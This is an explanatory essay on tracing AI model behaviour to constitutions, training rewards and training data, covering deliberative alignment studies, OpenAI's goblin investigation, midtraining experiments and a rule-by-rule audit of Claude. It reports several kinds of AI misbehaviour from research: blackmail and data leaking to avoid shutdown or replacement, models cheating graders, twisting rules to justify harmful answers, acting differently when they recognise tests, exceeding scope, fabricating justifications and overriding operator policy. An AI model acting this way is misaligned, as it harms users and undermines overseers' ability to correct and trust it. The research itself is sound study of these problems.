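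The model also generates the quotation itself, from memory. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) prints the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, as it refuses to list equipment for a fentanyl laboratory. The model cites a clause against assisting non-violent wrongdoing, "including manufacturing of harmful weapons", and continues, "Indeed, fentanyl is a drug." The general part of the clause covers the request, but the example about weapons doesn't, so the refusal probably didn't depend on the exact wording.

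### Deleting the clause

To test whether the quoted clause caused the output, an investigator could delete or edit the clause, alter the reasoning that quotes it, or compare the model with one trained without the policy. Deleting the clause takes a lot of compute here, because the investigator has to remove it from the training material and train the model again.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) came closest to this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b on short five-rule constitutions, with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and preferring six cheeses. The training combined documents about the constitution (as in model spec midtraining), examples written with the constitution in view, and reinforcement learning with a judge. They then repeated the training with the harm rule removed from both the constitutions and the judges' criteria. For the test, they rewrote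 313 harmful requests as maths problems, which makes them harder for a model to refuse.

| Model | Harmful answers after this training | After 60 further steps that rewarded harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8.1% | 81.9% |
| Trained with the harm rule | at most 1.4% | 55.0–64.3% |
| Trained without the harm rule | at most 0.7% | 58.7% |

The constitution training made the model safer and partly resistant to the later training, but neither effect required the harm rule. A model could therefore quote the harm rule in every refusal even though deleting the rule would change almost nothing.

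The rule may still have had an effect. OpenAI had already taught the original model a safety policy, so the new rule may have duplicated one it knew. A cleaner test would start from a model with no safety training. Harmful answers were also so rare that a small effect would not have shown up, and each constitution went through only one training run.

When Khursheed and colleagues generated their examples, gpt-oss-20b sometimes reasoned from its built-in policy instead of the constitution it was given. They had a judge discard those examples. This filter relies on what the reasoning cites, so it would pass an example in which the built-in policy determined the answer but the model cited the constitution.

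### Altering the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning as a whole affects refusals. For each of 2,446 requests, they had four models write five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. They scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and compared the standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a request with the standard deviation among answers that share the same reasoning.

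| Model | All answers to a request | Answers with the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

For gpt-oss-20b, the finished reasoning almost completely determines whether the model refuses, but finished reasoning usually contains the decision already. The reasoning in the fentanyl example ends with "Must refuse." A refusal after those words shows that the model acts on its stated decision, but it doesn't show that the clause before them contributed to the refusal.

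Some other models act on their reasoning less consistently. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal numbers how likely the model is to refuse. The estimate fell sharply as the reasoning ended in poorly aligned reasoning models, but little or not at all in safety-aligned ones.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where the decision forms by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and letting the model continue ten times. They used 32 requests per model on which the outcome varied with the reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the spread of outcomes shrank gradually, as one would expect if the model deliberates. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it often shrank sharply after the first sentence. On one request, this model refused all 15 times when its reasoning began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but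 nearly always complied when it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". Neither opening mentions a rule, so any clause quoted later would have come after the outcome was largely settled. However, this model learned by imitating another model's reasoning and had no documented safety training of its own.

Khursheed and colleagues inserted a reminder of the constitution instead. They took models that had learned to give harmful answers and started their reasoning with either "My constitution says" or a neutral phrase about restating the problem. The reminder lowered the rate of harmful answers in 11 of 12 trained models. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 pairs of runs. In 524 of those, the model refused only with the reminder, and in 153 it refused only with the neutral phrase, a net effect of about 11 percentage points. Mentioning the constitution can therefore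 cause refusals, although most of the harmful behaviour remained.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the quoted clause. This would be fairly simple with an open model. In the shoe shop example, an investigator could swap the fraud clause for one about medical advice, cut the reasoning just before "so I must refuse", and let the model continue 100 times. If it refused as often as with the original clause, the clause's content would have made little difference at that point.

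### Unsafe answers and the base model

Researchers have also tried to trace the unsafe behaviour that remains after deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven reasoning models write policy-based examples and trained six smaller models on them. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, it often gave mostly safe answers in eight attempts at the same request. The unsafe answers still tended to come with reasoning in the style the model had learned.

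Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to the base model, meaning the smaller model as it was before this training. They run both versions on the same request and answer, take each version's internal vector $h$ at the last token, and calculate the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{base}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{base}}\rVert}.$$

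The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe answers. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28.2 to 35.4 percent on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 7.6 percent on a maths test and 11.4 percent on a general knowledge test. Choosing at random made almost no difference, so the measure reflects something related to safety.

But similarity is weak evidence of origin. The new training taught the model to refuse based on a policy, so such refusals would probably move the trained model's vector away from the base model's regardless of where the unsafe answers came from. A causal test would be to give the same training to base models that differ in their unsafe behaviour and check whether the trained models fail on the same requests.

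### Agreement with the policy

Because deletion takes a lot of resources, researchers often measure whether the reasoning agrees with the policy. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) generated reasoning about five safety policies in two ways. First, a single model wrote the reasoning in a single pass. In the second method, several copies of the model took turns correcting and extending the reasoning, and a final copy removed repetitive or misleading steps. Claude 3 Sonnet graded the results from 1 to 5.

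| What the grader compared | Single model | Several copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with policy | 3.85 | 4.27 |
| Answer with policy | 4.85 | 4.91 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.99 | 5.00 |

Kumarage and colleagues call these scores "faithfulness". In research on written reasoning, that word usually means that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which this grader couldn't observe. It compared texts, so it would give the same score to reasoning that led to a refusal and to reasoning written to fit a refusal the model was going to give anyway. The scores also hint that reasoning and answers can differ in how well they match the policy. The single model's reasoning matched noticeably less well, but its answers matched almost as well, though scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference.

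Training makes agreement even less informative. OpenAI selects examples in which the reasoning refers to the policy, so a model trained on them will tend to produce matching reasoning whatever causes its answers.

A model may also behave well for a reason that isn't in the policy. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on rules against covert actions such as lying and falsifying work. Covert actions became much less frequent, but part of the improvement probably came from the models recognizing that they were being tested. Even if a model's reasoning quotes the right rule and fully agrees with the policy, the model might not follow that rule outside a test.

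### Omitted influences and reinterpreted rules

Estimates of how often reasoning omits an influence vary widely. Before training, Turpin and colleagues' models failed to mention the hint 89 percent of the time. Young used a looser keyword search and found no related words in the reasoning for only about 12 percent of the answers that followed a hint. Both tests used hints that pointed to an answer, and there seems to be no comparable figure for policy clauses.

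A model can also mention the right rule and still justify breaking it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 8B for particular behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or recommending risky choices. They then gave it a constitution that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the constitution less and increasingly twisted its principles to justify what it had learned to do. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because angry readers would push for change. The same thing happened with harmless preferences. Models trained to prefer safe options found ways around a constitution that required risky ones, and vice versa.

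Khursheed and colleagues found the same pattern when the rules came from training instead of the prompt. After 120 training steps that rewarded harmful answers, 92 percent of the harmful answers from their constitution-trained models followed an argument that the rules didn't apply. The figure for the original gpt-oss-20b was 34 percent after the same rewards, and it often gave no justification. When asked about using stolen credit card details without detection, one constitution-trained model cited its rule against serious harm and concluded that the request complied because it was a "non-lethal crime".

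This can happen without anyone rewarding rule-breaking. Yong and Bach (2026) report in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after ordinary training on maths or code, models justified answering harmful requests by assuming that the user had good intentions.

In the reward experiments, the researchers know what made the models break the rules because they caused it. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model had a narrow understanding of harm. That reading of the rule may still be a real step towards the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that reasoning can accurately record how a model reached its answer and still be motivated, meaning that the model was working towards a conclusion it already favoured. Rewording the rule to close the loophole might then do little, because the model could find another one.

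### Checking the quoted rule against the action

A quoted rule can be useful even if it didn't cause the answer. Anyone with the policy can check whether it contains the quoted words, whether the rule covers the request, and whether the answer obeys it. In the credit card case, a reader can reject the claim that only lethal crimes cause serious harm without knowing why the model made it. Khursheed and colleagues mention a real incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A reader can detect that violation just by comparing the reasoning with the action.

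In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model do this check itself. The model drafts an answer, scores it from 1 to 5 against every principle in its prompt, and revises the draft if any score is below 3. They argue that models are better at spotting violations in their drafts than at avoiding them, and found that the procedure especially reduced serious violations. Because the model scores its draft against every principle, it can't pass the check by citing only the ones that suit its answer, but it could still interpret a principle too generously.

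Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to carry out a similar review in a single response. In adversarial tests, the trained models refused about as often as before but explained more of their refusals by citing principles. This makes refusals easier to check, but also shows that a model can learn to cite principles more often without refusing more often. For attribution, their method has one advantage over deliberative alignment, because the principles stay in the prompt. An auditor who doubts that a cited principle mattered can delete it and run the model again.

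## Tracing behaviour to principles and rewards used in training

When a model has learned a principle only in training, an auditor can't delete it from a prompt to see what changes, and retraining a large model without it is very expensive. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cheaper comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI traced an odd habit of ChatGPT to a reward used in training. Less than a week later, researchers working with Anthropic published experiments that started from the training data instead. They had trained models on chosen documents and measured which values the models picked up.

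### The goblin investigation

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors around the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This option added a system prompt that described the model as a "playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for "playful use of language".

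Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}=\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78.$$

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. (The 26.7 alone compares Nerdy with all traffic, including Nerdy itself.)

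A general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. But the ratio fits several other explanations. The prompt's request for playfulness might have been enough to produce the goblins, people who choose a nerdy assistant might ask more about fantasy games, or training might have taught the model to respond to this prompt with goblins. Sending the same questions with and without the prompt would rule out a difference in what users ask. It wouldn't show why the prompt had its effect, because removing the prompt leaves the trained model unchanged.

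OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

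OpenAI was right to compare outputs for the same task, since this removes differences in subject matter. But the 76.2 percent is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the advantage was. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. OpenAI doesn't report replacing "goblin" with "bug" in an otherwise identical output and scoring it again, which would have isolated the word's effect.

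### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet the investigators found that creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. In an invented example, mentions might go from 10 to 40 per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it. The prompt can't have directly caused the second increase, so something in the model itself must have changed.

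Later training could then have strengthened the habit. Some of the playful outputs that earned high rewards mentioned creatures, so the model wrote about creatures more often. Developers reuse such outputs as fine-tuning examples, and training on them makes the model mention creatures even more. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

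GPT-5.5 provides some of the best evidence that the goblin mentions no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning creatures to Codex's prompt. OpenAI also published a command that removes this instruction, which lets anyone test the instruction's effect. Only OpenAI could run a similar test on the reward that it blames for the goblins.

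OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without that reward. To fix the behaviour, it both removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, so even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that wouldn't show which change was responsible.

Experiments on small open models make the explanation more believable but also complicate it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points in one experiment, so the habit hardly spread to other prompts.

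Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread further when the training prompt left the model close to its default character. This suggests that the goblin habit should have stayed mostly within a distinctive personality like Nerdy. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through examples, not rewards. When they used rewards, on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat, cheating spread easily to other prompts. Qwen3-4B learned to cheat under a programmer's prompt, where it cheated in 49.8 percent of responses. Under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating, it cheated in 53.6 percent.

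Outsiders had little chance of finding the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post published before OpenAI's explanation, reports about an hour of tests on five GPT models. Its author asked each model ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and only 2 of the 50 answers without a system prompt mentioned goblins. The author took this as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause and leaned towards coding personas instead. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the same post, came closer by guessing that some raters liked goblins and that a quirk of training had exaggerated their preference.

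### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) controlled the training from the start. Their method adds a stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from a large collection of general text, and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec and the reasons behind it.

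The simplest experiment used two specs that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec justified the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were each trained on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

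Since the conversations were identical, they can't explain the difference between the models. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, which makes a fluke less likely. They also trained other models on the documents followed by general instruction data that didn't mention cheese. These models picked up the intended values less well, so the values depended on both the documents and the cheese conversations. Replacing one document with another is like changing "45 days" to "47 days" on the shoe shop's returns page, except that each change requires a new training run.

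Li and colleagues then tried a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned only on single-turn conversations, with no email or tools.

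| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result, but the documents mattered less as the number of examples grew. At the largest sizes tested, up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions after training on reasoned examples alone. This is another case of overdetermination, because removing the documents from training at that scale would change almost nothing, even though they have a large effect when examples are scarce.

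Li and colleagues also tested which kind of content in a spec does the work. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. All three got the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety policy to justify harm:

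| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse | Qwen3-32B, policy misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

The amounts of data were equal, so the advantage of explanations is unlikely to come from extra training. But the experiment changed the explanations for all five rules together, so it can't show whether one explanation produced most of the improvement.

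### Gemini, and a test where the effect faded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. The team started from a short list of positive traits instead of a full spec, though the document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the traits improved the model on all four safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training conversations. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of fine-tuning. But the team went many weeks without a positive result from midtraining, and its early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities.

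They report no controlled comparison between models trained on rival documents, like the one that makes the cheese experiment convincing. They did find that early midtrained models could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. An auditor who asks a model to recite its principles may therefore learn little about which ones affect its behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result for a related kind of document. The researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One learned from 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, another from 230,000 in which AIs behaved badly, and the third from neither. All three then had the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests,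 the first two versions mostly scored about the same, and on tasks where the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

These results don't directly contradict Li and colleagues. The documents told stories about AIs instead of explaining a spec. OpenAI also left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents work best when followed by examples of good behaviour. Still, a document's influence can fade during later training, so an effect measured right after midtraining may not persist in the released model.

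### *Teaching Claude Why*

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with a fault in a released model, as OpenAI did, but tested their ideas about its cause by retraining. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three possible causes: safety training that accidentally encouraged such behaviour, side effects of training for other abilities, and gaps in safety training that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AIs.

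They mainly attribute the blackmail to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail scenarios had the model working as an agent. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the Claude character. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

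That last result is weaker evidence about the cause, because a remedy can work whatever caused the problem, as with xAI's ban on consulting Musk's opinions. Kutasov and colleagues also report that further reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvements. But that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't rule out side effects from training for coding or other abilities. Retraining the model without the tasks for those abilities would be a more direct test.

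Their comparisons of training data are more informative. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option, averaged over three kinds of scenario:

| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
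| The same advice without a final rewrite based on the constitution | 19% |

The assistant resists in both sets of temptation examples, so the improvement from 15 to 3 percent must come from something other than the action. The most likely cause is the ethical reasoning. The result was similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 examples. The advice data did even better with only 3 million tokens, although the user faces the dilemma in those conversations, not the assistant.

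The bottom row comes closest to measuring the influence of the constitution. To create the advice data, Claude wrote a response, reviewed it against the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote it to match. Leaving out the rewrite raised the rate of harmful actions from about 1 percent to 19 percent. Some of that difference may come from revising the response, regardless of the constitution. Asking Claude to rewrite the responses without showing it the constitution would separate the two effects.

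The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Unlike with the early Gemini models, the models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better.

### From a tendency to a single sentence

All these results are rates over many outputs. A rate can sometimes support a conclusion about a single output. Suppose a Nerdy user sees the word "goblin", and suppose the rate in other traffic shows how often that user would have seen it anyway. The share of Nerdy mentions that wouldn't have occurred without the personality is then

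$$1-\frac{1}{78}\approx 0.99.$$

This works only because the ratio is so extreme, and it assumes that Nerdy users ask the same kinds of questions as everyone else. Even then, it measures the effect of the personality as a whole and doesn't separate the prompt from the reward. There is no comparable figure for a goblin in an ordinary reply, because the habit had already spread to the replies that would serve as the baseline.

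The effect of a principle is rarely this easy to identify. If a model tells a customer with sore feet to see a doctor, the advice could come from a principle about honesty, one about the user's wellbeing or one about preventing harm, or from the many web pages that give the same advice. In the cheese experiment, a model's preference for a bus over a taxi would depend jointly on the documents and the conversations, so there is no natural way to separate their contributions.

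A developer with enough computing power could in principle rescore one sentence using two models, one trained with a principle and one without it:

$$\ln p_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)-\ln p_{\text{without}}(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the difference is 1.5, but two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ by 1.5. The result is then no evidence that the principle had an effect, and the developer needs to train several models of each kind. For a constitution with 50 principles and four seeds per version, the reduced versions alone require 200 training runs. The answer could still be misleading, because the model may have learned the same thing from elsewhere, as with the harm rule that Khursheed and colleagues left out.

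### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution avoids most of this retraining by estimating how much each training example influenced an output. The best-known technique, influence functions, gives a training example $z$ and an output $z'$ the score

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, and the loss $L$ is low when the model gives a text a high probability. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ describes how small changes to those numbers would affect the loss on one text. The matrix $H$ corrects for how these effects change as the numbers change. A high score means training on $z$ made $z'$ more likely. The formula seems able to trace a single output to training texts, which the comparisons of rates can't do.

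Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-scoring examples are the right ones. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or connected two things in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then took the cases that only the full model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. With the best of three versions of the technique, the results were as follows:

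| What the output depended on | Top ten from the removed set |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity, as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative, and word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were more loosely related to the output. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The training data may also let a model learn the same fact in several ways. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 well-documented facts right, and the model trained without the connecting sentences still got about 400 of them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

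In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a text the model has generated. They train the model slightly towards that text and slightly away from it, then measure which training examples become more or less likely. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes in a review of earlier studies that influence estimates often correspond only weakly to the effect of removing the data.

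Rosser and Lee ran such removal tests on the open model OLMo 3 7B, using a shortened version of its fine-tuning. They ranked 25,000 training examples by their estimated contribution to each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model produce such phrases less often. Deleting all the bold formatting from the data also didn't reduce the model's use of bold text.

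The methods did work in some cases. When Rosser and Lee mixed harmful financial advice into harmless data, the best method found 97 percent of the harmful examples, and removing what it found eliminated the bad behaviour. They suspect OLMo already had most of the other habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any chat training could bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. Refusing harmful requests was the exception, and removing the right examples did reduce refusals.

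The interpretability company Goodfire had more success with a narrower fault. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The fault appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers compared the change in the model's internal numbers with the difference between the answers in each pair. Removing the 30,000 best-matching pairs out of 378,000 and training again reduced harmful responses by 63 percent. Removing all the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers reduced harmful responses by 84 percent.

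In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers planted goblins in preference data, and a model trained on it mentioned them in about half of its responses. The researchers used Goodfire's tools to find the planted data and largely remove its effect. This shows that a tool can recover a cause its makers planted, but Goodfire sells the tool, and OpenAI's goblins appeared over a longer period and in several models.

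In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in the training data instead of individual examples. When a user asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Their software finds features of a prompt that set off such behaviour and matches them to patterns in the training data. It needs access to that data, so they demonstrated the tracing on Tülu 3, an open model, rather than on Claude.

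Training-data attribution has therefore made some behaviours easier to trace to their source. When the training data is open and the fault is narrow, researchers can find a batch of examples linked to the fault and confirm its effect by training without it. They still can't name the principle behind a single chatbot sentence, because scores for single outputs are too unreliable and methods can disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a preferred claim about the data.

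Even a perfect score would identify only a training example, and one example can express several principles. Developers could make it easier to trace an example to a principle by labelling each example when they generate it. Kutasov and colleagues split the constitution into sections before generating their advice data, and the Gemini team generated examples for one trait at a time. If each example kept a label for its section or trait, a developer could add up the scores for each label or train again without that group. However, a label would record only which principle prompted an example, and the model might have learned something else from it. Google DeepMind generated examples in which Gemini asked for clarification of vague requests, and the model learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

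## Auditing a model against each rule of its constitution

Finding out what one principle did in training takes a lot of resources, so auditors usually check only whether the model obeys the principle. They take each rule in the constitution, put the model in situations where it could break the rule, and count how often it does. Anyone who can send messages to the model can run such a test. But the resulting compliance rate doesn't show whether the rule caused the behavior, because a model can also comply due to an existing tendency, a different rule, or chance.

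### The 205-rule audit of Claude

Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 extract 205 rules from Anthropic's constitution, then tested successive Claude models on them. The rules covered 19 areas, such as honesty, avoiding harm and conflicts with operators.

Extraction can change what a rule means. In the constitution, Anthropic mostly chooses to cultivate good judgment rather than give the model clear rules, so some of the 205 rules turn advice about weighing considerations into a pass-or-fail test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents, including this constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. An expert judged 95 percent of a small sample faithful to the original text, but the extraction tended to drop qualifiers. For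 example, "never promise refunds without a manager's approval" might become "never promise refunds". A shop assistant that promised a refund with approval would then seem to break the rule, so dropping qualifiers inflates violation rates.

The researchers used an auditing tool called Petri to test each of the 205 rules. For each rule, Opus 4.5 invented a scenario and pushed the tested model to break the rule over as many as 30 turns. Opus 4.5 then scored the transcript on 38 scales, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and the researchers flagged transcripts with high scores. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each flagged transcript with the constitution and marked it as a confirmed violation, a borderline case or a false alarm. Borderline cases went to a second round, where each was marked as either a confirmed violation or a false alarm. The researchers also checked some transcripts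 by hand.

| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% |

Anthropic has since released several models. It says Sonnet 5 adheres to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did, and in the Opus 5 system card it describes that model's adherence as particularly high.

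### False alarms and missed violations

The reviewers rejected 181 of the 310 flags, or 58 percent. For Sonnet 4.6 they rejected 16 of 20. High rejection rates are common when violations are rare, just as most positive results are false when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. Sonnet 4.6's violation rate therefore depends on four transcripts, and it would have doubled if the reviewers had confirmed four more flags.

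The researchers' appendix has a second set of counts, with fewer flags and fewer confirmed violations. The Claude models rank in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Sonnet 4.5 has 8 violations instead of the main table's 15, and Opus 4.5 has 7 instead of 9, which puts their rates at 3.9 and 3.4 percent. The gap between these two matters because the researchers believe that Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model with special training on the constitution. Its rate is 2.9 percentage points lower than Sonnet 4.5's in the main table but only half a point lower in the appendix. With about 200 transcripts per model, even the larger gap could easily be due to chance.

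Claude models extracted the rules, wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so they might have been lenient towards other Claude models. Rhodes and Singer tested for this in their own data by scoring the same answers with a Claude judge, a Google judge and an OpenAI judge. Changing the judge shifted the two Claude models by at most 4.5 points relative to the average of all the models, and not consistently in one direction. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 2 and 15 percent.

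Petri also missed violations. The researchers tested the 55 most important rules again with the software from *Chunky Post-Training*, which searches for single prompts that reliably trigger a behaviour. In most of the violations it found, the model had invented facts. In one case, a prompt required Sonnet 4.6 to conclude that someone should save $154.47 a month. The model correctly calculated $132.42, then gave the required figure and justified it with a made-up adjustment.

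Most rules had only one transcript per model. A model that breaks a rule in one of every five such conversations would pass a single test 80 percent of the time. The audit is therefore much better evidence of how well a model follows the constitution as a whole than of how well it follows any particular rule.

### When obeying one rule breaks another

Four of the seven violations by Opus 4.6 involved denying that it was an AI. In one, an operator had given the model a human persona, and it told a customer that it was "Megan Rivera, a real member of the CapitalPath customer success team". Under the constitution, Claude should follow operators' instructions within limits and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Semafor points out that an AI instructed to lie has to break one of these rules.

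Such a violation helps with attribution. Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to call itself Megan Rivera without the persona, so its failure on the honesty rule is good evidence that the operator's text influenced the answer. In an opposite case, Opus 4.5 cancelled a customer's subscription and refunded $59.94 against the operator's policy, explaining that the policy wasn't right for the customer's situation. An auditor who recorded only "broke the operator's rule" would miss the most likely explanation, that a principle about treating users fairly outweighed the rule.

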